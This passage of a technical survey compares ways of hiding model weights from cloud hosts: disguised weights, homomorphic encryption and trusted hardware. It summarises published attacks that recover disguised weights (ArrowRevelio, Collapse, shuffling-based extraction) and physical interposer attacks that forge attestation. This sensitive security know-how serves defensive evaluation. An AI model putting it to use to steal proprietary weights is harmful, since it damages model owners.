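Guo and colleagues tested their attack on models whose owners publish them but want to prevent merging. Merging combines several models fine-tuned from the same public one, typically by adding all their changes to the public weights. Someone can use it to take a specialised skill from another company's model without paying for training. Merging works only if the models' weights are in matching positions, so owners can disrupt it by reordering or transforming their own model's weights.

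In the main experiment, Guo and colleagues merged eight image classifiers, one of them with disguised weights, and tested the merged model on that classifier's task. Without the disguise, accuracy averaged 67.23%. Disguising the weights with permutations and scaling reduced it to 5.49%, and the attack restored it to 66.39%.

The attack reverses the disguise's permutations exactly, but for the invertible matrices in attention layers, Guo and colleagues prove only that the error is no larger than the fine-tuning change. This guarantee is weak because an attacker who ignored the disguised weights and used the public ones would have an error of exactly that size. Their method finds the matrix that brings the disguised weights as close as possible to the public ones. If the weight matrix is square and invertible, the fit is perfect, so the attacker recovers the public weights and none of the fine-tuning.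 In the two-by-two example, the attacker would get back 1 and 2 rather than 1.1 and 2.1.

High accuracy after merging is not strong evidence that the attack recovered the weights either. The attack could not reverse one defence's changes to the hidden layers, so Guo and colleagues replaced those layers with the public ones, and the merged model still reached 60.80% accuracy.

The attacker in this study downloads a published model. A cloud host with a reordered copy of a fine-tuned model has everything this attacker has, so it can use the matching attack unchanged.

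### Removing a shared mask

ArrowCloak's mask prevents direct matching because it turns every column in a new direction. But all the columns contain the same arrow v, and Liu and colleagues used this to break the scheme with an attack called ArrowRevelio.

Suppose the fine-tuned columns are (1.1, 0, 0) and (0, 2.1, 0), and the owner adds 3 and 7 times the mask (0, 0, 10). The disguised columns are then (1.1, 0, 30) and (0, 2.1, 70). The mask changes only the third position, so an attacker who ignores that position can match the columns as before. A real mask affects every position, but it is still the direction in which the columns vary most, so a standard statistical method can find it. In the three models where Liu and colleagues measured this, the estimated direction was within 0.032 degrees of the true one.

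In tests on six combinations of model and task, including classifying text and images and generating pictures, ArrowRevelio put between 99.92% and 100% of the columns back in the right place. The recovered classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94.39% to 99.54% of test inputs. For BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, the attack took less than 12 seconds. It used only the public model and the disguised weights, and never queried the protected model.

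The obvious fix is to use more masks, which Liu and colleagues tried on BERT. Each extra mask adds to the corrections the trusted hardware must make. The last column of the table compares this correction work with the work of doing all the protected multiplications inside the trusted hardware.

| Independent masks | Columns matched | Same answer as the original | Correction work |
|---|---|---|---|
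| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

The task has only two possible answers, so 48% agreement is no better than guessing. The defence therefore works with 512 masks, but with that many the trusted hardware does as much arithmetic as it would running the protected layers itself, so the owner has no reason to use the GPU.

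Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker owns the device. A cloud host that pairs trusted hardware with an ordinary GPU sees the same disguised weights and can download the same public model. The attack requires nothing else, so it works equally well for the host.

### One attack on seven schemes

Zhou and colleagues asked whether any combination of the usual tricks would be safe. They showed that the weight transformations in seven published schemes, including ArrowCloak, are all special cases of

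$$(W + S + L)\,D\,\Pi$$

W is the secret matrix. S changes a small fraction of its entries, L adds a few shared masks, D rescales the columns, and Π shuffles them. Trusted hardware can reverse each operation with little computation, and each leaves most of the information about the columns' directions intact. An attack on the general formula therefore threatens every scheme that combines these operations, including new ones.

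Their attack, called Collapse, compares several disguised versions of the same weights to remove the masks. It then matches the columns to a public model and fine-tunes the result on a labelled set at most 1% the size of the owner's training set. Zhou and colleagues tested it on four models with between 86 million and 1.54 billion parameters, using three language tasks and one image task.

As a black-box baseline, they fine-tuned the public model on the same examples without using the disguised weights, which gave an average accuracy of 62.51%. They also fine-tuned the original, undisguised model, which reached 91.11%, about the most an attack could be expected to achieve. Collapse averaged between 90.33% and 90.63% against each of the five published schemes they tested, and reached 89.97% against the full formula. Each accuracy figure comes from a single run, but the gap between 62% and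 90% is far too large to be due to chance.

The disguises do stop an attacker who doesn't try to undo them. Using the disguised weights as they were gave only about 0.65 times the baseline accuracy.

The attacker in this study is again a device owner. Zhou and colleagues exclude cloud services whose customers can only send queries, because those customers never see any weights. A cloud host that supplies the GPU does see the disguised weights. It also needs labelled examples, but for a spam filter it could collect emails and label them itself. The result therefore applies to a host whenever the owner's model is derived from a public one and the host's GPU receives the disguised weights.

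### Shuffled values in encrypted inference

Shuffling has also failed in a system that otherwise uses encryption. Nonlinear functions account for 75 to 90% of the delay in some encrypted transformers, so designers have looked for ways to compute them without encryption. One solution is to show the intermediate values to the client, who computes the functions and returns the results. This makes inference tens of times faster, but a client who saw the values in order could solve for the weights, so the server first shuffles them into a new random order for every query.

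Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, found that a client can match the shuffled values across queries, because shuffling changes only their order. If one query gives 0.31, 2.40 and −1.20, and a nearly identical query gives 2.41, −1.21 and 0.32, the client can pair each value with the closest one. The client can get nearly identical queries by sending the same prompt repeatedly, because the encrypted arithmetic introduces tiny random rounding errors. These differences also provide enough independent equations to solve for the weights.

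The client never learns the true order of the units, so the weights come out permuted. As the two-unit example showed, a consistently permuted network works as well as the original.

Li and colleagues tested the attack on two small language models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2. It took tens of thousands of queries, which they estimated would cost less than a dollar at commercial prices. The stolen copy of GPT-2 at first had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 47.92, compared with 21.11 for the original. At most six minutes of fine-tuning lowered the copy's perplexity to 21.15. The attack becomes less accurate as models grow, and Li and colleagues did not test it on large ones.

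The attacker here is the client who sends the queries. The email provider's host cannot use the attack if it sees only ciphertexts. The host could use it if the provider saved time by letting the host compute the nonlinear functions on shuffled values, since the host could send itself the same email thousands of times. A provider that sold its filter through such a system would face the attack from its customers.

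### Defences that might still work

Defenders often suggest using fresh randomness each time, which works better for inputs than for weights. GELO hides a new set of inputs in every batch, so an attacker who collects many batches still has only one view of each input. Mixing was still not enough on its own. When Belikov and Fedotov added only weak random inputs to each batch, an attack recovered some of the real inputs almost perfectly. Much larger random inputs, making up 5% of the batch, stopped the attack.

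Weights stay the same from one query to the next, so each new disguise gives the attacker another version of the same weights to compare. Zhou and colleagues found that changing the disguise more often can make recovery easier, because Collapse removes the masks by comparing four versions. Li and colleagues' attack also succeeded when the permutation changed with every query.

Training a model with no public ancestor is more promising. Liu and colleagues ran ArrowRevelio on a fine-tuned GPT-2, using an unrelated public model with the same architecture instead of its real ancestor. ArrowRevelio matched only 0.09% of the columns, compared with all of them when it used the right ancestor. The recovered model's accuracy on a task with two possible answers was 51.83%, close to guessing.

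Training from scratch defeats matching, but not every attack. Li and colleagues' method uses no public model, and Collapse needs one only after it has removed the masks. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could complete the attack without one. Training from scratch is also too expensive for many owners of large models. A linear spam filter is cheap to train, but training it from scratch may not protect its weights. Standard training methods for linear filters usually lead to a single best set of weights, so a host that trained its own filter on similar emails might get weights close enough to match.

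An owner can also try to move the weights further from the public model. Guo and colleagues did this during fine-tuning by penalising attention weights that stayed too close to their starting values. After their own attack, the merged model's accuracy was 27.42% instead of 66.39%, and the protected classifier lost less than one percentage point on its own task. But the penalty protects only against merging, and the permutations in the hidden layers remain as easy to reverse as before.

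Zhou and colleagues propose mixing both columns and rows in pairs, so that no disguised column corresponds to a single original one. This reduced Collapse to the black-box baseline on average, but results ranged from 0.78 to 1.31 times the baseline, so the attacker still gained something in some cases. The new scheme took about as long to run as ArrowCloak. They tested it with an attack designed for the older schemes and left attacks aimed at the new one for future work. ArrowCloak also resisted the attack its designers had in mind, but it was broken about a year later.

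Added noise has to be large to prevent matching. In the two-by-two example, exact recovery is guaranteed until the total change reaches 1.58, about 11 times the fine-tuning change. Noise that large would destroy what the model had learned unless trusted hardware removed its effect afterwards. If the noise follows a simple pattern, such as a few shared masks, the attacker can find the pattern. Zhou and colleagues note that completely random noise would hide the weights well, but that removing its effect takes as much computation as the multiplication the owner wanted to hand over.

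## How fast encrypted classifiers run

Homomorphic encryption hides weights well but is slow, and published timings vary widely. A common benchmark is ResNet-20, a small network that sorts tiny photographs into ten classes. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2022 CKKS version that took 2,271 seconds per image on one CPU thread. *FHEON* reports 403 seconds on a consumer processor, and *HyPHEN* (2023) reports 1.40 seconds on a GPU. Most of this 1,600-fold difference comes from the hardware and from how each program arranges data inside its ciphertexts.

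### What a timing includes

Latency is the wait for one answer, and throughput is the number of answers per hour. An encrypted classifier can have long latency and still have high throughput, because a ciphertext has thousands of slots and an operation takes the same time however many are filled. Nguyen and colleagues write that CryptoNets, a 2016 network for handwritten digits, takes about 250 seconds per image but classifies about 59,000 images an hour. The two figures are consistent if each 250-second run handled about 4,100 images at once.

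Papers often divide a batch's running time by the number of images in it and call the result amortised time. Njungle and colleagues report 8.86 seconds per image for ResNet-20 in a batch of 512, so the whole batch takes about 76 minutes. It also needs 99 gigabytes of memory. All the inputs in a batch must normally be encrypted under the same key. The email provider can do this because it encrypts everything under its own key, but a 76-minute delay would be too long for its customers.

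Timings often exclude one-time work, such as generating and uploading the evaluation keys and preparing the weights. This is reasonable for a filter that will process millions of emails with the same keys. Excluding network time is harder to justify, because the host has to return a ciphertext for every email or batch.

A model owner cares most about whether the host can read the weights. *Fiona* (2026) describes the usual setting as one where the server holds the weights in plaintext, so it can prepare them in advance and apply them without multiplying ciphertexts by each other.

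### Google's examples

Google's HEIR is a compiler that turns an ordinary program into one that computes on encrypted data. Kun (2026), in *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project*, gives timings for four models on a single CPU thread:

| Model | Time with encrypted input |
|---|---|
| Credit-card fraud classifier | 2 seconds |
| Network anomaly detector | 30 seconds |
| Recommender | 5 minutes |
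| Ten-layer "hotword" network | 20 minutes |

The fraud classifier takes 0.5 milliseconds without encryption and about 4,000 times longer with it. It is an easy case because its input fits in one ciphertext and the calculation is short enough to need no bootstrapping. The larger examples need 60 to 90 gibibytes of memory. The weights are readable in all four examples.

The factor of 4,000 probably understates the slowdown for a busy service. The fraud classifier does fewer than 20,000 multiplications, which a modern processor can finish in roughly ten microseconds, so most of the 0.5 milliseconds was probably the fixed overhead of calling the software for a single transaction. An unprotected service that processed transactions in batches would spread that overhead across each batch.

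In Kun's log, the key-holder's encryption of the input took 19 milliseconds. Decrypting the answer took 0.49 milliseconds, almost as long as the whole unencrypted classification. An email provider that encrypted only its weights would not have to encrypt each email, but it would still have to decrypt the answers. If the host returned one ciphertext per email, the provider would save almost no computing time by outsourcing a classifier this small. It could save more if the host packed thousands of scores into each ciphertext, but the scores would be delayed until enough emails arrived.

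Kun reports that colleagues ran the encrypted recommender in about 500 milliseconds on a GPU similar to Nvidia's H100. The unencrypted version takes 10 milliseconds on an ordinary CPU, so the encrypted version takes 50 times as long even with a powerful GPU. When both run on one CPU thread, the slowdown is about 30,000 times. It would probably also be well above 50 times if both ran on the same GPU, especially if the unencrypted version processed many inputs at once.

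The 50-fold figure is still useful for estimating how long a user would wait. It understates the cost overhead, because a second on the GPU costs more than a second on a CPU thread. If a GPU second cost 40 times as much, for example, the cost overhead would be 2,000-fold.

### Language models

The language model BERT-Base is often used to classify text, so it could plausibly filter spam. *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) lists GPU systems that run it under encryption. Thor takes 602 seconds. Powerformer takes 344 seconds, but its designers replaced some of the model's functions with ones easier to compute under encryption, and had to retrain it. *Tricycle* (Lim, Kalagi and colleagues, 2025) reduced the time to 100.5 seconds for a 128-token text on one GPU, without such replacements.

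Without encryption, BERT-Base does about 11 billion multiplications on a text of that length, which takes a modern GPU a few milliseconds. Tricycle therefore probably takes more than 10,000 times as long.

Galanopoulos, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model*, ran a DNA classifier of about the same size on one GPU. Classifying a single example of 103 tokens took 6,683 seconds (1.86 hours), 66 times as long as Tricycle took for a slightly longer text, so model size alone is a poor guide to running time.

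The genomic system is slower even though the client does some of the computation. The client holds the key, so it can decrypt intermediate values, compute the nonlinear functions exactly and encrypt the results again. Galanopoulos and colleagues involved the client because a version that ran entirely on the server exceeded their GPU's 80 gigabytes of memory. With the client's help, peak memory use was under 10 gigabytes. The 1.86-hour figure excludes network time and comes from only one input.

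Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi described generating text entirely under encryption as an open challenge. On 30 November 2026 the company Belfort released Bel-0, which does this with Llama 3.1 8B, a public model with eight billion parameters. Bel-0 runs on eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, starts answering within five seconds and then produces about two tokens a second (De Poorter, 2026, *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*). Belfort's *Current limitations* gives the speed as 1.7 tokens a second.

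Bel-0 accepts prompts of up to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, and the prompt and answer together cannot exceed 513 tokens. A spam filter needs only a one-word answer, so the speed might be acceptable, but many emails are longer than the prompt limit. Bel-0 also handles only one request at a time. Judging by its memory speed, a single B200 should produce 250 to 500 tokens a second for one user without encryption. If it does, Bel-0 uses about 1,200 to 2,400 times as much GPU time per token.

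The network is a smaller problem. Each request adds about 0.5 megabytes of traffic, or 1.4 megabytes if the server sends a 100-token answer one token at a time. The evaluation keys total about 45 gigabytes and would take an hour to upload at 100 megabits a second. Preview users skip this upload because they all share one secret key, but anyone can generate that key, so Belfort recommends the preview for test data only.

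None of these systems hides weights from the host. Tricycle and Bel-0 protect the user's text, and Llama's weights are public anyway. Galanopoulos and colleagues say they do not claim to keep the model confidential. Their provider holds the weights in plaintext, and the client sees enough intermediate values to work them out.

### What it takes to encrypt the weights

Nguyen and colleagues split their image classifier, PRICE, between a trusted machine and a cloud. In their algorithm, the cloud multiplies encrypted features by plaintext weights, so it can read the weights of the final layer. PRICE therefore does not provide a measurement with encrypted weights, although they call the cloud's part an "encrypted final-layer classifier".

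The timings still help estimate how fast an encrypted linear filter would run. In the ten-class tests, the cloud took about 18 milliseconds to multiply 512 encrypted features by 5,120 unencrypted weights. Hiding a linear filter's weights from a host that can read the email requires the same kind of multiplication, but with the weights encrypted and the email in plaintext. The host would have to encode every new email, whereas PRICE encodes its weights once. Even so, tens of milliseconds per email is a reasonable estimate for a filter with a few thousand weights.

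That would be fast enough for email, but thousands of times slower than the same computation without encryption, since an ordinary processor does 5,120 multiplications in a few microseconds. In PRICE, the trusted machine waits about 37 milliseconds for the network and the cloud, so it would get its answer sooner if it ran the last layer itself.

For a neural network, the host also has to multiply ciphertexts by ciphertexts. In *Partially Oblivious Neural Network Inference*, Rizomiliotis, Diou and colleagues (2022) studied the case where an owner wants to hide a network's weights from the cloud that runs it. They found that multiplying two ciphertexts and then relinearising the result took 19 to 34 times as long as multiplying a ciphertext by a plaintext, depending on the encryption settings. Encrypting all the weights in a fully connected layer made its multiplications 20 to 36 times slower.

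But both kinds of multiplication usually require rescaling afterward, which returns the numbers to their normal scale. When Rizomiliotis and colleagues included it, the factor fell to between three and four. A complete network also spends time on rotations and nonlinear functions, which take about the same time whether or not the weights are encrypted.

*HeLayers* (2020) measured complete networks both ways, always with encrypted inputs. CryptoNets here is a version of the digit classifier mentioned earlier, and AlexNet is a much larger network that classified CT scans.

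| Task | Readable weights | Encrypted weights | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CryptoNets, one image | 0.48 s | 0.56 s | 1.2 |
| CryptoNets, 8,192 images together | 13.5 s | 41.3 s | 3.1 |
| AlexNet, one image | 181.9 s | 358.1 s | 2.0 |
| AlexNet, per image in a small batch | 90.1 s | 282.6 s | 3.1 |

The ratio is higher for batches, probably because a program that puts a different image in each slot needs few or no rotations, so multiplications take up more of the total time. Encrypting AlexNet's weights also increased peak memory from 124 to 223 gigabytes for a single image. Preparing the network for encryption, by replacing functions such as max(0, y) with squares, reduced its accuracy from 86.1% to 80.6%. The owner would lose that accuracy even if only the inputs were encrypted.

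These are the most relevant measurements for an owner with a neural network. They suggest that a system that already encrypts its inputs becomes two or three times slower when it also encrypts the weights. At that rate, Tricycle might take roughly 200 to 300 seconds with encrypted weights, or longer if the extra noise forces the host to bootstrap more often.

Memory could be a greater obstacle for large models. If a ciphertext holds 32,768 weights in two polynomials, each with 65,536 coefficients of 500 bits, every weight takes up 250 bytes instead of the usual two. Llama 3.1 8B would grow from 16 gigabytes to two terabytes, more than the combined memory of Bel-0's eight GPUs.

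### Faster matrix multiplication

New algorithms have made some encrypted arithmetic much faster. *Fast Homomorphic Linear Algebra with BLAS* (Bae, Cheon and colleagues, 2025) cites an older program that took 3.8 seconds to multiply a plaintext matrix by a small encrypted one. Ordinary software does the same calculation without encryption in about 20 microseconds, so the encrypted version took about 190,000 times as long. The older program spent much of its time rearranging numbers inside the ciphertexts.

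Bae and colleagues avoid most of this rearranging. A CKKS ciphertext is a pair of polynomials, so a set of ciphertexts that holds a matrix M corresponds to two ordinary matrices, A and B, with

$$S A + B \approx M$$

where S depends on the secret key. Multiplying both sides by a known matrix U gives

$$S(AU) + BU \approx MU$$

The host can therefore compute AU and BU with ordinary matrix software, and the results are an encryption of MU. If U is encrypted as well, the host needs four such products and some extra steps.

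Bae and colleagues report that multiplying large square matrices under encryption takes only 4 to 12 times as long as in ordinary double-precision arithmetic. On one CPU thread, multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns took 6.8 seconds with one of them encrypted and 41.2 seconds with both encrypted. Multiplying a matrix by a single list of 4,096 numbers took 0.43 seconds with one of them encrypted and 0.88 seconds with both encrypted. The 0.88-second figure assumes that the owner has already converted the encrypted matrix to a special format, which is practical for weights because they stay the same.

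Homomorphic encryption therefore need not be thousands of times slower for every task. However, the slowdown of 4 to 12 times applies only to large matrix products, so an owner would need to process thousands of inputs at a time to benefit fully. It is also measured against double-precision arithmetic on a CPU, whereas neural networks usually run at lower precision on much faster GPUs. Besides matrix products, a network also needs nonlinear functions and, if it is deep, bootstrapping.

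Specialized chips may help with those parts. Kun considers programmable chips (FPGAs) and custom-made chips even more promising than GPUs, and Belfort plans dedicated hardware by 2029. *FAME* (2025) presents an FPGA design for multiplying two encrypted matrices, so it could support encrypted weights. It notes that earlier work on accelerators typically assumed a plaintext model. But a chip that speeds up every encrypted operation equally would not change the relative slowdown from encrypting the weights too.

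### Encrypting only some of the weights

Rizomiliotis and colleagues proposed saving time by leaving most of the weights unencrypted. When the owner encrypted only 20% of the weights, the multiplications in a fully connected layer were about four times faster than when all the weights were encrypted, not counting rescaling.

To test whether this was safe, they simulated an attacker who replaced the missing weights with zeros, averages or random numbers. For a network that classified small photographs, hiding 30% of the weights made the attacker's copy no better than guessing. For a simpler network that classified handwritten digits, hiding the same share at random reduced the attacker's advantage over guessing only from 89 to 84 percentage points.

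The attacker in this test had too little data to train the missing weights. An email host could collect and label emails, then use them to train the missing weights, much as the Collapse attack fine-tunes the weights it recovers. The result for photographs is therefore weak evidence that partial encryption would protect a spam filter.

### Sharing the work with the owner or a second cloud

Bootstrapping is often the slowest part of running a deep network under encryption. *Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Biswas, Chartier and colleagues, 2025) reports that it took 63% to 82% of the running time in Orion, a leading encrypted-inference system. The paper's system, SAFHIRE, avoids bootstrapping by leaving the nonlinear functions to the client, as the genomic classifier does. This made it up to 7.6 times faster than Orion on one thread.

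The drawback is more traffic, up to 170 megabytes for one image with ResNet-20 and 499 megabytes with the larger ResNet-18. Biswas and colleagues also report that ResNet-20 can take as little as 25.7 seconds with a GPU and a connection of 1.25 megabytes a second. Sending 170 megabytes at that speed would take 136 seconds, so either the faster run sent much less data or the reported time excludes some of the transfer.

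SAFHIRE's server holds the weights in plaintext, and the system shuffles intermediate values to hide the weights from the client. Our email provider could divide the work the same way but hide the weights from the server instead, by encrypting them and acting as the client itself. The provider already knows the weights, so it would not need the shuffling. It would have to encrypt the values again after each layer, because a server that saw a layer's inputs and outputs in plaintext could solve for the weights.

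This makes sense only for wide networks. Galanopoulos and colleagues point out that the client's work grows with the width of the layers and the server's with the square of the width. In Kun's fraud example, encryption took 19 milliseconds. If that ciphertext could hold about 32,000 numbers, encryption would take at least 0.6 microseconds per number. A processor can do thousands of ordinary multiplications in that time, so a layer would need to be thousands of units wide before the provider saved any work.

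Alternatively, the provider could have a trusted module do the steps that the host cannot. *Computation on Encrypted Data using Data Flow Authentication* (2017) tested this on a small neural network with encrypted weights and inputs. The host did 64% of the operations on encrypted data, and a trusted module did the rest. One classification took 0.86 seconds.

Secret sharing replaces most of this computation with messages between clouds. A linear filter on readable email needs hardly any messages, but a neural network needs many. In the three-machine protocol from Goss and colleagues, multiplying two shared numbers takes eight messages of one number each, or 64 bytes if each number is eight bytes long. The fraud classifier's multiplications would therefore need about 1.2 megabytes of messages, which would take about a tenth of a second to send at 100 megabits a second. Its nonlinear functions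 would add more traffic.

At the same rate, ResNet-20's roughly 41 million multiplications would need 2.6 gigabytes. Practical protocols reduce this by masking whole lists of numbers together, but the parties still have to wait between layers. If a message and its reply take 20 milliseconds and the network needs 100 such exchanges, waiting alone takes two seconds. Sandia's 2020 timings of SCALE-MAMBA, a multi-party framework, do not include this delay because all the parties ran on one machine.

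### How the methods compare

Weight disguise is usually much faster than encryption. The overhead factor was about 1 for AloePri and 5.5 for the GELO prototype, although both hide prompts rather than weights. For ArrowCloak, which is designed to hide weights, the factor appears to be about 150, based on the prototype's timings.

The estimates in the table depend on assumed speeds for unprotected classifiers. The AlexNet estimate assumes that a CPU classifies an image in less than a tenth of a second.

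| Method | Task | Hardware | Overhead factor | What is hidden from the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption (HEIR) | Fraud classifier | One CPU thread | About 4,000 | Input |
| Homomorphic encryption (HEIR) | Recommender | One CPU thread | About 30,000 | Input |
| Homomorphic encryption (HEIR) | Recommender | GPU, compared with unprotected CPU | 50 in time | Input |
| Homomorphic encryption (Tricycle) | BERT-Base, 128 tokens | One GPU | Over 10,000 (estimate) | Input |
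| Homomorphic encryption (Bel-0) | Llama 3.1 8B | Eight GPUs | 1,200 to 2,400 (estimate) | Prompt and answer |
| Homomorphic encryption (Bae and colleagues) | Large square matrix products | One CPU thread | 4 to 12 | One or both matrices |
| Homomorphic encryption (*HeLayers*) | AlexNet | CPU | Over 3,500 (estimate) | Input and weights |
| Homomorphic encryption | Linear filter, readable email | CPU | Thousands (estimate) | Weights |
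| Secret sharing | Linear filter, readable email | Two clouds | About 2 in arithmetic | Weights, unless the clouds collude |
| Disguised arithmetic in code | Seven neural networks | CPU | About 62 | Weights, with no proof |
| Weight disguise (ArrowCloak) | One block of a language model | GPU and trusted hardware | About 150 (estimate) | Weights, until ArrowRevelio and Collapse broke it |

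## Trusted hardware and what cloud deployments use

Trusted hardware avoids most of the slowdown of encrypted arithmetic because the processor computes on the weights themselves, which it keeps in memory that the host cannot read. But the owner has to trust the chip maker and everyone with physical access to the machine.

Early versions protected only a small part of one program. Intel's SGX, which Schlögl and Böhme used in 2020, reserved 128 megabytes for all the protected programs on a machine, enough for about 31 million numbers. Newer chips can protect a whole virtual machine, the simulated computer that cloud customers normally rent. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute notes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that developers no longer have to write special software for these machines. Tom's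 Hardware reports in *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* that Intel plans to phase out SGX in favour of TDX.

### How an owner releases the weights

The email provider would use a protected virtual machine as follows:

1. The provider packages the filter's program and operating system as an image. It encrypts the weights separately and keeps the key.
2. The host starts the image. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the host never receives. It also computes a hash of the image, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program.
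3. The processor signs a report that contains the hash, the version of the chip's own software, and a public key created inside the virtual machine. Its signing key comes from a secret built into the chip at manufacture.
4. The provider's key-release service checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved image. If the filter uses a GPU, the service checks a report from the GPU too.
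5. If everything matches, the service encrypts the weight key so that only this virtual machine can open it, and sends it over.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside protected memory and starts classifying emails.

Steps 3 and 4 are called remote attestation. If the host changed the program to print 3, −2, 5 and −4, the hash would change and the provider would withhold the key. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes the same sequence for classifiers that run on its GPUs. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* adds that attestation should be mutual when the model and the data belong to different parties. Here, the email provider both owns the model and submits the emails, so one check is enough.

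Unlike a homomorphically encrypted filter, the program inside the virtual machine produces unencrypted results, so it can indicate to the cloud company which emails to delete. It should release only the label, not the exact score.

Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it is safe. An approved filter that wrote its weights to an error log would still pass attestation. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists threats that the company's design does not protect against, including flaws in the inference code, a compromised key-release administrator, side channels (leaks through timing or other by-products of computation) and physical attacks. The host can also switch the machine off.

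### Measured overheads

Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, ran Llama 2 language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on Intel servers, with and without protection. They report that protection reduced throughput by less than 10% and increased latency by less than 20%. Part of TDX's overhead came from using a virtual machine. Compared with an unprotected virtual machine, which a cloud customer would otherwise rent, TDX's overhead was about 3 to 7%.

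These figures are for models that fit in the memory of one processor. When a model ran on two processors, TDX's overhead rose to 12 to 24% and SGX's reached 230%, mainly because the software placed data badly across the two processors' memories. On a rented Nvidia H100 GPU, protection reduced throughput by 4 to 8%, with smaller losses for larger batches and longer inputs. Intel supplied hardware for the study, but Chrapek and colleagues published their configurations so others can repeat the study.

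Protection can slow small models much more. *Mind the Trust Gap*, by Biderman, Narayan and Ré at Stanford, timed a private chat system with models running on an H100, with protection on and off. The system was built for their Minions project, which pairs a small model on the user's computer with a large one in the cloud. For a model with 32 billion parameters and inputs of about 8,000 tokens, protection added less than 1% to latency. In batches of 4 to 16, a model with 8 billion parameters ran about 4.6% slower and one with 3 billion about 28.5% slower. Attestation took another two to six seconds at the start of each chat, but a spam filter would need it only when the machine started.

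The GPU does its arithmetic at nearly full speed in protected mode. Most of the delay comes from the encrypted channel that carries commands from the main processor. A small model finishes the work for each command quickly, so the fixed delay per command is a larger share of its running time.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured this delay on Nvidia's newer B200. Each command took 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.45 without it. A model with 9 billion parameters needed about 185 commands for each step of its output, which added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.51. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a sequence of commands and sending it as one. In a simplified test program, this reduced the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

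The software therefore affects the slowdown more than the chip does. With an unmodified serving program, an 8-billion-parameter model lost 34 to 39% of its throughput on one B200. With a patched program, a 72-billion-parameter model lost a median of 1.2% across ten combinations of input and output length, and at most 6.5%. An even larger model, spread over four or eight GPUs, lost about 1.5 to 3%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company that benefits from low figures, but they compared protected and unprotected runs on the same machine and published the bad results along with the good ones.

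Two other tests agree with these results. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that its attestation software did not slow inference on an H200 GPU any more than the protected machine already did. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly stable gap in throughput between protected and unprotected runs, although the larger of its two models reached its limit at fewer simultaneous requests when protected.

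All these tests used models that generate text, whereas a classifier reads a long email and gives a one-word answer. On eight GPUs, that kind of work slowed down more. Asad and Grunseid's large model lost about 14% of its performance when it produced 256 tokens per request, but only a few per cent at 2,048. The extra slowdown came from encrypted traffic between GPUs, so a classifier that fits on one GPU would avoid it. A classifier as small as BERT-Base would probably lose more to the delay on each command, unless its owner bundled the commands.

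A linear filter needs no GPU, so the whole classifier can run inside protected hardware. The owner then doesn't need schemes like ArrowCloak, which send disguised weights to an unprotected GPU. None of these studies measured a linear filter, but the 3 to 7% overhead that Chrapek and colleagues found for TDX is a reasonable guide. That is a factor of about 1.05, compared with thousands for the same filter under homomorphic encryption.

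### Physical attacks

Since 2025, several teams have broken the protection assumed in the speed tests. Their physical attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that an attacker inserts between a memory module and its slot. KU Leuven says its Battering RAM device costs less than 50 euros. SecurityWeek reports that the TEE.fail interposer costs under $1,000. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists parts totaling $159.

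| Attack | Year | Memory it works on | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 2025 | DDR4 (older servers) | Read or altered protected memory |
| TEE.fail | 2025 | DDR5 (current servers) | Extracted secrets, including attestation keys |
| DDRop | 2026 | DDR5 (current servers) | Altered protected memory and, on Intel TDX, forged attestation |

The attacks are possible because chip makers left out some protections so that they could encrypt very large memories quickly. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes, so someone who watches the memory can recognise repeated values. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that the processor also cannot check whether the data it decrypts is the latest version or an old one that an attacker has kept in place.

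Forged attestation is the worst of these results for a model owner, because the host no longer has to break into the owner's virtual machine. The host can start its own virtual machine, run a program that prints the weights, and make the chip report the hash of the approved filter. The signature is genuine, so the owner's service sends the key. De Meulemeester and colleagues forged a report this way even under the stronger of TDX's two memory-protection settings, though that setting did stop them from switching another customer's virtual machine into a mode that exposes its memory.

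An attacker who steals an attestation key from one machine can use it to sign false reports elsewhere, and attestation does not normally show where a machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which an attacker diverted a connection from the intended server to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the diversion.

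An owner who accepts a report from any genuine chip therefore relies on the physical security of every such chip. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations endorse the machines they control, so that customers can reject all others. This would stop an attacker with a second-hand server, but the endorsing organisation could still attack its own machines.

### The vendors' replies and the host with a screwdriver

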